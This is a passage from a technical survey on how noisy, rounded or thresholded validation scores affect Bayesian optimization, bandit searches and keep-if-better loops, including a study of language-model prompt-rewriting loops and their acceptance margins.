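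The Gaussian process's noise parameter can describe seed noise and fresh added noise, but not sampling error, because similar settings share much of that error. The model fits the shared error as part of the smooth function it is learning. A search that handles seed noise and added noise perfectly still converges on the setting with the best holdout score, which may not have the best true score.

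### Why expected improvement fails with a lucky incumbent

For a candidate with a predicted score m and uncertainty u, and a best score so far of b, the usual rule for picking the next candidate computes

expected improvement = (m − b)·Φ(z) + u·φ(z), with z = (m − b)/u

where Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. The formula takes b as exact. With noisy scores, the highest reading is usually a lucky one.

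Suppose the incumbent's true score is 0.9420 and the search must choose between two settings. One is close to the incumbent, with a predicted score of 0.9450 and an uncertainty of 0.3 points. The other is in an unexplored region, with a predicted score of 0.9370 and an uncertainty of one point. With the correct b, their expected improvements are 0.32 and 0.20 points, so the search tries the nearby setting. If noise raised the incumbent's measured score by one point, b is 0.9520 and the expected improvements fall to 0.001 and 0.029 points. The unexplored setting's expected improvement is now about 30 times larger, so the search passes over a nearby setting that would probably have been an improvement.

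A common fix sets b to the model's estimate for the incumbent, which reduces the effect of a lucky score. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that this rule often proposes clusters of similar candidates and explores too little. This happens because the rule still treats the estimate as exact. If the model's standard deviation for the incumbent is 0.71 points, the formula gives the incumbent an expected improvement of 0.28 points over itself.

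*Noisy expected improvement*, which Letham and colleagues derived, works as follows:

1. The model draws a set of possible true scores for all the candidates tried so far.
2. Within that set the best true score is known, so the rule computes ordinary expected improvement against it.
3. It repeats this for many sets and averages the results.

Because each set is a joint draw, the rule accounts for correlation. Suppose two new candidates have the same prediction and uncertainty as the incumbent, but one has a correlation of 0.9 with it and the other has none. The simple repair gives both 0.28 points. Noisy expected improvement gives the first 0.13, the second 0.40 and the incumbent itself zero, because a candidate that rises and falls with the incumbent is unlikely to beat it by much.

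A weakness of the rule is that it never scores the same candidate twice, because a candidate cannot improve on itself. Letham and colleagues say this prevents its use when the options are discrete. With continuous settings, it can still learn about a promising region by trying points close together.

The *knowledge gradient* measures how much one more score would improve the final choice, calculated as the average increase in the best prediction. Suppose two candidates are tied at the top, each with an uncertainty of 0.71 points, and a new score has one point of noise. Re-scoring either of them is worth 0.16 points by the knowledge gradient and nothing by noisy expected improvement. The knowledge gradient can therefore make use of repeated queries if the operator allows them.

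Picking the candidate with the highest observed score at the end of the search brings back the winner's curse, so searches with noisy scores usually return the one with the best predicted score.

### What the repairs gained in tests

Letham and colleagues compared their rule with three others on four artificial problems with two or six parameters and one or two constraints. Each search began with 5 settings and then proposed nine batches of 5, for 50 evaluations in total. They repeated every search 100 times with new noise.

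Noisy expected improvement did best on three of the four problems and tied for best on the other. The most informative comparison is with a method that used the same model and differed only in taking shortcuts to handle noisy scores and constraints. The two methods are identical without noise, so the whole difference in their results comes from how they handle noise. Predictive entropy search, which picks the candidate expected to reveal most about where the optimum lies, tied on one problem and did worse than the method with shortcuts on the other three.

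Different noise levels may explain part of that reversal. Predictive entropy search had done well in earlier tests on two standard functions, Branin and Hartmann6, with a noise standard deviation of 0.03. Letham and colleagues used 5 for Branin and 0.2 for Hartmann6. The earlier tests also ran one evaluation at a time, while Letham and colleagues ran batches of five. A ranking of search methods at one noise level may therefore not hold at another, which matters to an operator about to add noise to a working tuner.

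Two trials at Facebook used real measurements. In one, the team tuned six parameters of a ranking system whose measurement error was about as large as the effects the team was looking for. After 31 spread-out configurations, the rule proposed three more, and one of them beat the existing system and all 31. In the other, the team tuned seven compiler settings to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. It ran 30 spread-out configurations, then 70 that the rule proposed, and the 83rd was the best. Neither trial included a competing method.

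All the methods in the artificial tests received the true noise variance, and none ran on exact scores. The results therefore show which rule performs best when the noise variance is known, but not how much the noise reduced the search's progress.

### How many evaluations noise costs

Theory gives a minimum for that cost. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, asked how many evaluations T any method needs to bring its average regret down to ε. For the Matérn kernel, a common choice for tuning, they proved that T must be at least of the order of

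(σ²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν)

where d is the number of hyperparameters, ν is the smoothness that the kernel assumes, and B limits how complicated the function can be. For the squared-exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, the second factor is only (log(B/ε))^(d/2).

The proof uses functions that are almost flat except for one narrow bump of height 2ε. A method can reach regret ε only by finding the bump. Distinguishing a bump from a flat region takes on the order of σ²/ε² noisy readings, which gives the first factor. The second factor is the number of places where the bump could be.

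As with Sequential Halving, doubling the noise quadruples the minimum number of evaluations, whatever the kernel. If training seeds already contribute half a point of noise, adding one point raises σ² from 0.25 to 1.25, and the minimum grows fivefold. Halving the target regret increases the minimum more than doubling the noise does. With five hyperparameters and ν = 5/2, it takes 16 times as many evaluations.

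Scarlett and colleagues note that when the function is a draw from a Gaussian process, the total regret of a search with exact scores can stay bounded however long it runs. With noisy scores, the best upper bounds they knew of grew at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of evaluations. Adding the same small amount of noise can therefore hurt a search much more when training is deterministic than when it is already noisy.

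Under a fixed privacy budget, the noise variance σ² grows roughly in proportion to the number of scores T. The ratio T/σ² therefore stays roughly constant, so beyond some point a longer search no longer lowers the regret bound.

These results leave several things out:

- They describe the worst function in a large class, and a real tuning problem may be much easier.
- They assume independent, normally distributed noise, which excludes rounding, thresholds and the sampling error of a reused holdout.
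- They hide constant factors and treat the number of hyperparameters as fixed, so they give growth rates and no actual counts.
- They measure regret on the function being scored, which here is the holdout score, so they say nothing about adaptive overfitting.

Guarantees that a particular method succeeds were also weak when Scarlett and colleagues wrote. For the Matérn kernel, the best one applied only if 2ν exceeded d(d + 1). With ν = 5/2, that limits the search to one hyperparameter. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) adds that the standard guarantees are meaningful only if the search can run enough evaluations to become fairly certain about the whole space. Three values for each of six hyperparameters make 729 combinations, while many searches stop at 50 or 100 evaluations.

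### Rounded scores

Rounding always produces the same error for the same score, and neighbouring settings with similar scores get similar errors. Suppose four neighbouring settings have holdout scores of 0.9410, 0.9420, 0.9430 and 0.9440, and the operator rounds to whole points, so all four come back as 0.94. A model that treats rounding as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 points would put the standard error of their average at 0.14 points, but the average is 0.25 points too low. The model would also miss the steady rise in scores from the first setting to the last.

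At a rounding boundary, a tiny difference between scores becomes a full step. If the fitting program also estimates the length scale, it may fit these jumps with a short one, which implies that scores change abruptly from one setting to the next. A setting's neighbours then give the model little information about it, and the search becomes more like random search.

Noise present before rounding removes most of the problem. If seed noise has a standard deviation of half a rounding step, the average of many rounded scores from retrained copies lies within about 0.3% of a step of the unrounded average. The rounding error then behaves like independent noise. With half a point of seed noise and a one-point step, rounding raises the total noise from 0.50 to 0.58 points, so by the σ² rule the search needs about a third more evaluations. Rounding therefore does little damage when scores already vary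 by half a step or more between identical runs, and the most damage when scores are very repeatable.

When scores are repeatable, the model can treat each rounded score as an interval. A score of 0.94 means that the exact score lies between 0.935 and 0.945. The model then no longer treats the flat stretch as strong evidence, but its estimates are no longer normally distributed, so it needs an approximation in place of the simple formula.

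### Thresholds and yes-or-no answers

When the Ladder rejects a candidate, it returns the old best score, which an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would record as the candidate's own. With an old best of 0.940, a candidate at 0.70 would enter the model as 0.940, and the model would then predict that bad regions are as good as the best one. The operator has to tell the optimizer only that the candidate's score lies below a certain level.

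A yes-or-no answer needs another *likelihood*, the part of the model that gives the probability of each reply. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, kept the Gaussian process but had it predict the winner of a duel between two settings. One duel thereby also informs the model about similar settings that never took part. In the version that *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses, each setting draws a noisy score and the search learns only which was higher:

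chance that x beats x′ = Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (σ√2) )

where f is the true score. The one-bit ladder departs from this model in one respect. It stores the incumbent's score, so a lucky incumbent affects every reply until another candidate replaces it, whereas the formula assumes a new draw for each duel.

*Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) compares each new setting with the current best and allows a third reply, "about equal", when the two differ by no more than a small amount. This resembles an acceptance margin, but the reply distinguishes a near miss from a clear failure, which the Ladder's reply does not.

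A duel leaves more uncertainty than a score. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that the model's predictions stay uncertain even for settings already tried, so the usual rules for picking the next candidate need changing. One such rule, the knowledge gradient, was hard to adapt because looking one duel ahead takes a calculation that researchers had considered intractable. Wu and Gardner (2026) found an exact formula for it in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. The resulting rule often beat existing ones on their benchmarks, although they also describe a case where it does poorly.

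#### How much a single bit can teach

How much a search loses by receiving one bit depends mainly on where the threshold lies. Suppose the model expects a new score to follow a normal distribution, and the reply says only whether the score beat the incumbent. The reduction in the model's uncertainty (its variance) can then be compared with the reduction from the score itself:

| Incumbent's lead over the predicted score, in standard deviations | Chance of "improved" | Share of a full score's information |
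|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 16% | 44% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

When the outcome is a toss-up, the search needs about 1.6 replies to learn as much as from one score, which is a modest constant factor. When the outcome is nearly certain, the reply provides almost no information. After 50 random candidates, the incumbent is usually about 2.25 spreads above the average, and the reply for another random candidate provides about 8% of the information in its score. A model-based search can avoid some of this loss by proposing candidates predicted to come close to the incumbent, but it then learns little about the regions where candidates fail.

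#### Results from bandits

Research on bandits shows that a well-designed bit can be nearly as good as a full reward. *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (2021) describes a scheme for rewards between 0 and 1 that sends a 1 with probability equal to the reward, so the bits average to the true reward. The method loses only a small constant factor when the range of the rewards is about as large as their noise, and potentially much more when the range is wider.

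Validation accuracy illustrates both cases. A score of 0.94 sent this way gives a bit with a standard deviation of 24 points, as uncertain as testing the classifier on a single example. If the score came from 5,000 examples, nearly all the information from the holdout is lost. If all the scores are known to lie within two points of 0.94, the operator can stretch that range to fill the scale, and a bit then has at most two points of noise. If the scores themselves already have one point of noise, the search needs at most four times as many replies with bits as with the scores.

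More elaborate coding can remove even the constant factor. In *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies* (2020), each option's bit depends on all its past rewards, and the ratio between the regret with bits and the regret with full rewards approaches one in the long run. Lau and Jamieson (2026), in *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints*, reduce the feedback further, to one bit for a whole batch of trials. In broad regimes the regret still nearly matches that with unlimited feedback, even when the batch length is the square root of the total number of trials. They also prove that the one-bit limit causes some unavoidable regret even without noise, and this regret grows with batch length.

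The loss is not constant when the search knows only a limit on the variance of the noise. Luong, Dinh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* that the number of trials needed to find the best option then increases by a factor that grows like log(σ/Δ), where σ is the noise level and Δ is the gap between the best option and the others. With one point of noise, the logarithm only doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, when the gap shrinks from 0.1 points to 0.01.

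Their method checks whether each reward exceeds a randomly drawn threshold and weights the results so that they average to the true mean, apart from a small error from cutting off extreme values. It requires that the learner pick the threshold and that each trial draw a fresh reward, and a leaderboard rule allows neither. In the one-bit ladder, the threshold is always the incumbent's score, and the same candidate gets the same score each time on the same holdout.

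#### Searching by comparison alone

For continuous settings, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared a search that receives noisy scores with one that learns only which of two settings probably scored better. They considered functions shaped like a smooth bowl, with a single optimum. With normally distributed noise, no method that uses scores can bring the error below the order of

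√(dσ²/T)

after T queries on d hyperparameters. Their comparison method reaches an error that also shrinks like 1/√T. It picks one hyperparameter at a time and narrows down its best value by comparing points along a line, repeating each comparison until the answer is clear. Reducing noisy scores to comparisons therefore leaves the rate in T unchanged.

A larger loss may remain when there are many hyperparameters. Ignoring logarithms, the proven error of the comparison method is d times the lower limit, where d is the number of hyperparameters. With ten hyperparameters, matching the limit could take up to 100 times as many queries. Jamieson and colleagues left open whether better methods could close this gap.

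The rate at which the error falls depends on how quickly comparisons become unreliable as two scores get closer. With normal noise, a comparison between nearly equal settings is right only slightly more than half the time, and telling them apart takes a number of repeats proportional to one over the squared gap. If every comparison were right with some fixed probability above one half, however small the gap, the error could fall exponentially with the number of queries, T. Error-free comparisons on a holdout meet that condition for the holdout score. Adding noise to them slows the fall in error from exponential to 1/√T, a much greater loss than going from noisy scores to noisy comparisons.

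This result may not carry over to real tuning problems, which often have several local optima. The method also needs to compare any two points and to draw fresh noise with each repeat, which isn't possible under a rule that only compares candidates with the incumbent or that reuses stored replies.

### Private Bayesian optimization

How much noise harms a search also depends on where the operator adds it. In *Differentially Private Bayesian Optimization* (Kusner, Gardner and colleagues, 2015), the search uses unprotected scores, and only the final results are private. The algorithm selects the final setting at random, favoring those it predicts will perform better, and adds noise to the best score before reporting it. This resembles private selection, and the added noise does not affect the search.

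However, the final step can lose almost everything the search learned. With 1,000 possible settings, 100 evaluations, ε = 1 and a 5% failure chance, the algorithm's formula makes a setting predicted three spreads above the average only about 11% more likely to be selected than an average one. The proof must allow for large changes in the model's predictions when one validation example changes, and that allowance hardly depends on the number of examples. Kusner and colleagues checked one of their assumptions on real data by scoring 100 classifiers on pairs of validation sets that differed in one example. The scores agreed closely, as the method requires, but the researchers did not measure how good the privately selected settings were.

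Sopa, Avella Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization*, restate the earlier guarantee as an error with two parts, one that falls as the search makes more evaluations and one of order d^(3/2)/μ that does not. μ measures privacy, and smaller values mean more privacy. Detecting a change in one example is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on μ.

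Their own method, DP-GIBO, adds noise throughout the search. At each step, a Gaussian process estimates how the loss on each validation example would respond to a change in the hyperparameters. The method limits each example's influence to a maximum B, averages over the examples, adds normal noise with a standard deviation of

2B√T / (nμ)

and moves the hyperparameters a little in the resulting direction. T is now the number of steps and n the number of validation examples. With 5,000 examples, nine steps and μ = 1, the noise in each hyperparameter is about 0.12% of B. The privacy error therefore shrinks as the holdout grows. It still sets a floor, since beyond a certain number of evaluations the noise dominates and further evaluations bring no improvement in the guarantee.

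On a regression problem with 2, 10 or 20 hyperparameters, DP-GIBO performed close to its non-private counterpart. Random search kept pace with 2 hyperparameters but fell far behind as the number grew. On a medical-imaging dataset with 103 hyperparameters, DP-GIBO at μ = 1 clearly beat random search but remained somewhat worse than the non-private version throughout. These results show that a model-based search can still work with noisy scores. But DP-GIBO handles only continuous hyperparameters and looks for a local optimum, and random search is a weak baseline with 103 hyperparameters.

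DP-GIBO's optimizer also reads the loss on every validation example, so the operator must trust it with the holdout. If the search is an outside program or an AI agent, the noise has to go onto the scores before the search sees them. Pavlovic, Salgia and Zhao (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections*, give guarantees for both arrangements. Apart from logarithms, total regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

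√(γT) + γ/ε if the learner sees true rewards and only its choices must be private

√(γT) + γ√T/ε if each reward gets noise before the learner sees it

where γ measures how complex the function is. After 100 rounds, the privacy term is ten times larger in the second case. In the first, it becomes negligible next to the ordinary regret as the search goes on. In the second, the two grow at about the same rate, so the loss persists. For this second arrangement, *Local Differential Privacy for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proved lower limits on regret that hold for any mechanism and any learner.

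Even the second formula is optimistic for a reused holdout. It assumes that each round brings a new person whose reward needs protecting only once, but a holdout uses the same examples in every round.

### Signs of a wrong noise model

An operator who adds noise knows its size and can give it to the model. This is a practical advantage over rounding and thresholds, and it matters because a wrong value can cost more than the noise does. Suppose the spread and the noise are both one point, and the model has to estimate a setting from a single reading:

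| Noise the model assumes | Actual error of its estimate | Error the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.99 points | 0.10 points |
| 1 point (correct) | 0.71 points | 0.71 points |
| 3 points | 0.91 points | 0.95 points |

A model that assumes too little noise fits each score almost exactly and is ten times too confident. Its search tends to settle around settings that got lucky scores, and its predictions for them fall when the operator scores them again. A model that assumes too much noise pulls every estimate towards the average, and its search keeps exploring after it has enough evidence to concentrate on a good region.

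Most programs estimate the noise level σ from the scores, and the first check is whether that estimate is at least as large as the noise the operator added. If the operator adds one point and the program reports 0.3, the model has fitted noise as real differences between settings. The fitted length scale is often very short too, because a function that jumps between neighbouring settings can fit any set of scores without noise.

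A second check leaves out one score at a time, predicts it from the rest, and divides the error by the model's predicted standard deviation for a new reading. If the model is right, about one in twenty of these ratios falls outside the range −2 to 2. A much larger share suggests that the assumed noise is too low, and a share near zero suggests that it is too high. Rounded scores instead produce long runs of identical values and large errors where the score crosses a rounding boundary.

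A Gaussian process can assume the right amount of noise but the wrong distribution. Laplace noise falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.27% for normal noise. A Gaussian process that assumes normal noise gives such an outlier too much weight, and the search may then run several evaluations near it. Normal noise fits the model better, and DP-GIBO's privacy guarantee depends on it. Kuo and colleagues saw the tuners TPE and BOHB perform worse when they added Laplace noise, but neither tuner relies on a Gaussian process, so the result does not show how well a correct noise model would have worked.

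## The cost to loops that keep whatever scores better

A keep-if-better loop has no model of past scores that could average out errors. The loop uses each score only to decide whether the new version replaces the incumbent, but every later version builds on that decision. An acceptance margin makes the loop reject doubtful changes, but also some good ones.

### The two errors a margin trades

Take two classifiers that disagree on 4% of 5,000 holdout examples, so that the difference between their scores has an error of 0.28 points. If a change has a true effect of Δ points and the margin is η, then

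chance of acceptance = Φ( (Δ − η) / 0.28 )

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

| Margin | Useless change | Gain of 0.2 points | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 76% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 points | 19% | 43% | 81% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 points | 4% | 14% | 50% | 96% |
| 1 point | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4% | 50% |

Without a margin, the loop accepts a real half-point gain 96% of the time, but it accepts half of all useless changes. With a one-point margin, it accepts fewer than one in 5,000 useless changes, but only 4% of real half-point gains.

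The share of accepted changes that are real gains also depends on what the loop proposes. Suppose one proposal in ten is a half-point gain and the other nine do nothing. Without a margin, 18% of the accepted changes are real gains. With a half-point margin, the share rises to 60%, but the loop misses half of the real gains. With a one-point margin, the share is 96%, but the loop accepts only about one proposal in 260.

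Accepting a useless change does no immediate damage because it leaves the true score the same. But harmful changes can be accepted the same way. Without a margin, a change that lowers the true score by 0.2 points passes 24% of the time.

### The winner's curse inside a loop

A loop that keeps whatever scores better tends to accept changes with lucky scores. If the standard error is 0.28 points, the useless changes it accepts show an average gain of 0.22 points. Scores overstate accepted harmful changes even more. Hu and Tang calculate that when a change is worse by exactly one standard error and still passes, its score overstates it by 1.53 standard errors on average. With the same 0.28-point error, a change that loses 0.28 points passes 16% of the time, and its logged gain then averages about 0.15 points.

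Scoring several candidates per round makes this worse, because the loop picks the luckiest one before comparing it with the incumbent. Suppose every proposal lowers the true score by 0.1 points and the scoring errors are redrawn each time. With one proposal per round, the loop accepts 36% of proposals and loses 3.6 points over 100 rounds, though every accepted change appears to be a gain. With four proposals per round and independent errors, it accepts one in 83% of rounds and loses 8.3 points.

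A decline like that continues only if the scores keep getting new errors, from new holdout examples or newly drawn noise. If the search reuses one holdout and sees exact scores, the decline soon ends, because each accepted change has to raise the score on that same holdout again.

A scoring program that adds noise can either store the incumbent's noisy score or draw new noise for it at every comparison. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. If the program stores the score, then after 100 useless proposals the stored score will be about 2.5 points too high, and a half-point improvement will beat it about 2% of the time. If the program draws new noise each time, this error doesn't build up, but the loop accepts half of all useless changes and only 64% of half-point gains. Storing scores is the right defence against a search that resubmits candidates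 to average out the noise. In a keep-if-better loop, however, it also creates an unintended margin that new candidates must clear, and that margin widens as the loop runs.

### How a loop stalls

When a loop rejects a change, it starts again from the old incumbent, so small gains that fail the margin never add up. Early in a run, when good changes raise the score by a point or more, a half-point margin hardly matters. Once the remaining gains are about 0.2 points, the same margin rejects 86% of them, and a one-point margin rejects nearly all.

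Retrying a change on a reused holdout without added noise doesn't help, because the change gets the same score. Five 0.2-point gains submitted together would pass a half-point margin 96% of the time, but a loop that allows only one change at a time can't submit them that way.

Rounding stalls a loop in the same way if the loop rejects ties. If scores are rounded to the nearest point and the incumbent's unrounded score is 0.9410, a single change has to add at least 0.4 points to raise the rounded score.

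A loop stalled by too wide a margin and a loop that has run out of good ideas both log a long run of rejections, so the operator can't tell from the log alone whether to narrow the margin or stop.

### The selection-noise study

Hu and Tang's study, from October 2026, is the most detailed test of these effects in loops where a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model reads its current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on its holdout, the selection set, and replaces the current instruction with the best one if that scores higher. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance. They estimate each version's true effect to within 1.5 to 2 points, using another 600 items that the loop never uses.

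The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (school math problems). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction and ran for 20 rounds.

#### The margin that the model recommends

The paper's model treats the true effects of proposed changes as normally distributed, with average μ and standard deviation s. The measured gain adds an error with standard deviation e. If the errors are independent, the rule with the highest expected gain for a single decision accepts a change when its measured gain exceeds

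margin = −μ × e² / s²

If the average proposal is neutral, the right margin is zero, no matter how noisy the scores are. The right margin grows when proposals tend to be harmful, when the error is large, and when the proposals differ little from one another.

Most proposals were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. In pilot runs on TREC with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, first rewrites had an average effect of +5.6 points with a spread of 8.6, while later ones averaged −9.4 with a spread of 7.1.

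With 16 selection items and a per-item variance of 0.1, e is 7.9 points. The formula gives a margin of about 12 points for later rewrites, or two items out of 16. With 256 items, the margin falls to 0.7 points. For the first rewrite the margin is negative, so the loop should accept a version that scores up to 4.7 points lower. A single fixed margin would therefore be wrong for either the first rewrite or the later ones.

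#### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before the main runs. They tested four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds for each acceptance rule, and drew the failure examples from a separate pool so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The greedy loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. This excess fell by about 15 points in three of the combinations and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

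The true gains, in points over the starting instruction, were less regular:

| Model and task | Greedy, 256 items | Greedy, 16 items | Significance test, 16 items | Select-then-confirm, 16 items | Calibrated margin, 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 24.2 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 20.4 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
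| 1.5B, GSM8K | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

A larger selection set brought clearly larger gains on TREC but used 16 times as many scorings. On GSM8K the difference in gains was 1.6 points, well within the noise, and no rule at any set size gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77 there was almost nothing to gain, yet the greedy loops' scores on their own 16-item selection sets rose by 12.5 points.

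#### Stricter rules did not win

The three stricter rules all pick the best of the four rewrites and differ in what they require before accepting it:

- The *significance test* (a McNemar test at the 5% level) counts only the items on which the two versions disagree and asks whether the split is too lopsided to be luck.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the winner on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
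- The *calibrated margin* applies the paper's model, with μ and s from the pilot runs.

Over whole runs with 16 items, the calibrated margin ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

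The significance test did worse than greedy acceptance because it accepts few changes on such a small validation set. With 16 items, a new version needs at least five more wins than losses to be significant at the 5% level, a measured gain of 31 points. In eight runs on TREC, the smaller model's loops accepted two changes under the test and 22 under greedy acceptance.

Strict acceptance rules did better where proposals rarely helped. On GSM8K with 64 items, the search gained 2.7 points using the significance test and lost 1.1 using greedy acceptance, but eight runs of each are too few to rule out chance.

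The result is surprising because the calibrated margin had worked in an earlier test of single decisions, where Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for each decision. With 16 items, greedy acceptance made the instruction 0.47 points worse on average, while the calibrated margin improved it by 0.28 points. Most of the difference came from accepting changes less often, in 8% of decisions with the margin compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. About 59% of the changes accepted with the margin were still harmful, much the same as for greedy acceptance.

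### The lock-in hypothesis

Hu and Tang propose that reusing a selection set makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose an incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scores 74% on the selection set because it happens to suit those items. If a rewrite has a true accuracy of 63% and no such luck, it scores 63% and the loop rejects it. To be accepted, it would have to beat the incumbent's true accuracy by more than 14 points.

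That margin shrinks as the rewrite keeps more of the incumbent's lucky answers. A small edit changes few answers, so it keeps most of the lucky ones. If it keeps 10 of the 14 points, the margin is four points, and the three-point improvement still falls short. For a rewrite that changes many answers, the margin would be nearly 14 points.

Several measurements fit this account. With 16 items, the incumbent's score exceeded its true accuracy by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. When a change was accepted against an incumbent that had itself won a selection, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for a fresh set. A smaller overstatement is expected if a new version must beat an already lucky score, because part of its own luck only replaces the incumbent's.

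Runs that drew a new selection set each round offer a rough test. In one TREC setting with 64 items, these loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and ended with a gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The incumbent's lucky score appears to have been useful because it made changes harder to accept. But this comparison had only three seeds, the failure examples came from the selection set itself, and the loops with new sets had fewer valid rewrites to choose from in each round.

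The study doesn't establish that lock-in is why greedy acceptance holds up so well, or how large lock-in's net effect is. It is also unclear how much improvement lock-in prevents. In separate runs that scored every candidate on the 600 unused items, 16% of late rewrites appeared to be real improvements, but the loops accepted under 2%. Most of those apparent improvements were under 1.8 points, about the size of the measurement error, so the loops may have missed many small gains or none.

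### When a small holdout buys more search

Starting from an already good instruction made the loops' reported gains less reliable. Hu and Tang started a newer model from one of its own earlier results. On TREC, the average reported gain with 16 items was 14.8 points, but the real change was a loss of 1.5. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. Four of the eight seeds were added after the first results were in, so the comparison is exploratory.

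In tests of two published prompt optimizers, a small validation set much reduced the true gain only when it did not let the optimizer try more candidates. GEPA rewrites an instruction after reflecting on its failures and keeps a growing pool of versions. On TREC, with the same number of scorings, GEPA gained 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. The small set inflated the reported gain to 45 points, but it let GEPA try about 91 candidates instead of nine, and the extra search made up for the less precise selection. MIPROv2 searches a set of instructions fixed in advance, so a smaller validation set did not give it more candidates to try. The larger validation set raised its true gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

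For an operator who only needs an honest report of the gain, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never uses. This check takes a tenth as many scorings as the 16-item loop. It removes the average bias and cuts the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2.

The study covers only written instructions and tasks with fixed scoring rules. It did not test loops that edit training code, where a change can alter fewer predictions and the paired error can be much smaller.

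### Margins in three other loops

#### A wider margin for robot policies

Yu raised the margin for promotion in a robot-policy loop from 8 to 12 points after a policy with a lucky score had held the lead for 25 rounds. On a single evaluation of 100 episodes, a policy that is no better than the leader clears a 12-point margin about 5% of the time, and one that is truly 8 points better clears it only 31% of the time. In a simulation of the whole campaign, with 27 evaluations, the margin reduced the amount by which the winner's score overstated its true performance from 9.8 points to 5.2.

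Yu then applied both margins to the eight saved checkpoints from one training run. The wider margin reduced false promotions from five per 1,000 runs to one, but raised average regret from 8.15 to 10.00 points. Avoiding four false promotions per 1,000 runs therefore lowered success by an average of 1.85 points per run. The loss is probably smaller in other settings, because the last checkpoint of this training run was the best, and a rule that is slow to promote new checkpoints loses the most in that case.

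Yu's alternative is a sequential test that collects episodes until the evidence is strong enough to decide. It can stop at any time without raising the rate of false promotions above its limit. In the simulation, it detected an eight-point improvement 61% or 86% of the time, depending on the version, but took 700 to 920 episodes on average. On the saved checkpoints, one version had a regret of 6.06 points and made 67 false promotions per 1,000 runs. That version looks like the better choice for a loop whose main aim is a better policy.

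#### A loop with no margin

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, ran a loop that repairs an AI agent's handling of long chat histories. A fixed program classifies the agent's failures on 50 questions, and a language model writes a repair. If the repair helps on those questions, the loop tests it on 100 held-out questions and keeps it if the score rises or stays the same. Of the 16 repairs that reached this check in five runs, 14 passed.

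Four of the runs ended 5 to 10 points above their starting score, and the fifth ended one point above. The fifth run's five changes to the agent's instructions had measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The fourth change fixed five answers and broke five others, and the last fixed seven and broke six. Nakajima concludes that the loop kept accepting changes because of noise after the real gains had run out.

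The nine-point gain is also suspect. The agent's score just before each change stayed near 79% throughout, so the gain had disappeared by the next comparison. Nakajima attributes this to later changes reworking questions that earlier ones had already fixed, but a lucky measurement would produce the same pattern.

Nakajima proposes a margin of about two points and a rule that stops the loop once gains no longer exceed the noise, but tested neither. The margin alone would still let many useless changes through. A useless change that alters ten of the 100 answers has a 62% chance of fixing at least as many as it breaks, and a 38% chance of coming out two or more ahead and so passing the margin. The stopping rule might have ended the weak run at its nine-point peak, but that peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

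#### A second kind of evidence

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's successful repairs of scientific workflows into reusable skills and tools. A new skill must first reproduce the repair on its original task, starting from a clean state, and then raise the score on a separate set of validation tasks. Any increase is enough.

Over seven rounds, the system accepted 70 of 161 proposals, more than any system it was compared with, but had the lowest rate of erroneous promotions, at 1.23% against 3.80% to 7.25% for the others. Its score on new datasets rose from 77.7% to 91.3%. Without the replay check, the system kept only 55% of its gain over an agent that never changed, and without the independent validation tasks it kept only 59%.

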